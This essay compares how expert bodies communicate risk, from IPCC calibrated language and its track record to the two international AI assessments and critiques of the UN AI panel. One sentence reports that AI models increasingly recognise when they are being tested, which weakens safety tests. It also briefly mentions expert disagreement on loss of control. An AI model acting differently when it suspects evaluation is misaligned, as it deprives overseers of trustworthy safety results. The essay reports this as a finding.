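Forecasters give a number but often explain it only briefly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, publishes long explanations. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments review the second. The authors have to respond to every comment, and the 2021 report received about 78,000. Government delegates then approve a short summary line by line, with authors present to make sure it agrees with the chapters. This gives governments a reason to accept the result, but also a chance to soften it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this approval step the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

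Each probability term has a fixed meaning. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, is based on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses fixed terms for likelihood, which makes it easy to follow changes in its judgment. In 2001 the panel called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It said "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. The panel has also corrected mistakes. In 2010 it admitted that it had wrongly stated in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it then adopted a procedure for handling errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

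Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007, some of them in IPCC reports. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Few experts on a contested public question have such a good record over decades.

Even when a report's authors are accurate, though, readers can misunderstand them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave Americans sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the authors intended, even when they could consult the official definitions. In 2014 his team reported the same pattern in 24 countries. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers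 closer to the intended meaning.

Suppose events that the panel calls "very likely" happen 95% of the time, but a reader takes the phrase to mean 70%. The reader's average Brier score on those events will be worse than the panel's by the square of the difference, about 0.06. That gap is more than half the superforecasters' score on the Senate races, and stating the probability as a number could prevent much of it.

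### The two assessments of AI

AI has its own international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations have representatives on its advisory panel. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes rules under which the authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

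The January 2025 report summarized expert disagreement about loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The summary is honest, but it doesn't include how many experts held each view or a probability for any of them, so a reader would learn that experts disagree but not how worried to be.

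The second full report, published in February 2026, noted that AI models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes safety tests less reliable. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Both reports concentrate on the risks of general-purpose AI, so readers who want to compare those risks with the benefits need other sources.

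The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025 and gave it a broader remit, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members include computer scientists and social scientists. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa is an outsider on how AI works but knows a great deal about online disinformation, one of the panel's subjects.

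The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel warned that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, so readers can't tell how likely the members thought such outcomes were, or whether they agreed. The panel plans short briefs on urgent topics and another annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

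Critics responded within days:

- **Disagreement.** Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained that the panel had to document disagreements but published a "smoothed broad consensus". They wanted it to present competing views and use calibrated language for uncertainty.
- **Evidence.** They also pointed out that the panel criticised AI companies for assessing their own products but relied heavily on evidence from those companies and groups close to them.
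- **Priorities.** They could not tell why catastrophic risk got more space than the harms of existing systems, and noted that this matched the research interests of some prominent members.
- **Responsibility.** Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel defined AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them.

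The panel's funding drew further criticism in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Tucker and colleagues had earlier named the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and asked for the amounts, the conditions and each member's interests. They did not consider the missing details evidence of undue influence. They were not complete outsiders, since Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article has received Omidyar money.

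Treating the two assessments as independent confirmations overstates the evidence, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. He has also signed several of the public warnings. His views don't disqualify him, and both assessments have many other authors, but they would be more informative if their leaders had formed their opinions independently.

### Five ways of hearing from experts

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the nuclear, genetics, climate and AI cases.

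| Pattern | Attention | Independence of judgements | Openness to correction | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity letter | High: Einstein's name got Szilard a hearing | Low: three of the four authors of the 2014 AI article advised one institute | Low: the laureates' letter on modified crops set no date for a review | Mixed: Einstein was right about the chain reaction, but Germany was not close to a bomb |
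| Specialists' petition | Varies: biologists halted experiments in 1974, but Truman never saw Szilard's petition | Low to medium: Hinton and Bengio are old friends | Medium: the NIH relaxed its rules for gene splicing within four years | Mixed: gene splicing proved safer than its inventors feared |
| Counted consensus | Medium: the 97% figure on climate became well known | Medium: AI researchers answer surveys alone but have read the same papers | Medium: AI Impacts has repeated its survey | Good on what specialists think, though most early geneticists were wrong about race |
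| Standing assessment | Medium: IPCC reports make news, but few people read them | Medium: many authors, but Bengio helps lead both AI assessments | High: the IPCC has revised its conclusions for decades | Good on climate, too early to say on AI |
| Scored forecasts | Low: the 2022 tournament had no famous name to advertise it | High, if forecasters answer before they talk to each other | High: every resolved question exposes errors | Good over months, poor on AI benchmarks, unknown on extinction |

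Celebrity letters attract the most attention and do the least to correct errors, while scored forecasts do the reverse. Attention may even make correction harder, because someone who has warned millions of people has more to lose by changing their mind than an anonymous forecaster does. A celebrity could avoid this by relaying an assessment's findings, as Pope Leo did with specialists' concerns, but few people would repeat the range of uncertainty in an interview.

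Counts of how many experts agree need careful interpretation, because agreement is evidence of truth only if the experts have good grounds for their views. Climate researchers have decades of temperature records, but AI researchers who estimate the probability of extinction have nothing comparable, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Surveying AI researchers is still the best way to correct false beliefs about what they think, and experiments on communicating the climate consensus suggest that survey results would change those beliefs most.

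Standing assessments and scored forecasts could make up for each other's weaknesses. Before its next report, the UN panel could have each member privately estimate the chance that each of a few events will happen within a year, such as an AI agent completing a week-long software project without help. The panel could publish the median and spread of these estimates, then score them in the following report. Readers would see how much the members disagree and, in at least a few cases, what probability they meant by "may".

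Scores on such questions would show whether the panel understands how fast AI is improving, and the experts' own estimates of catastrophe depend partly on that speed. Good scores would not prove that the members were right about extinction, since the 2022 tournament found no link between such scores and forecasts of extinction.
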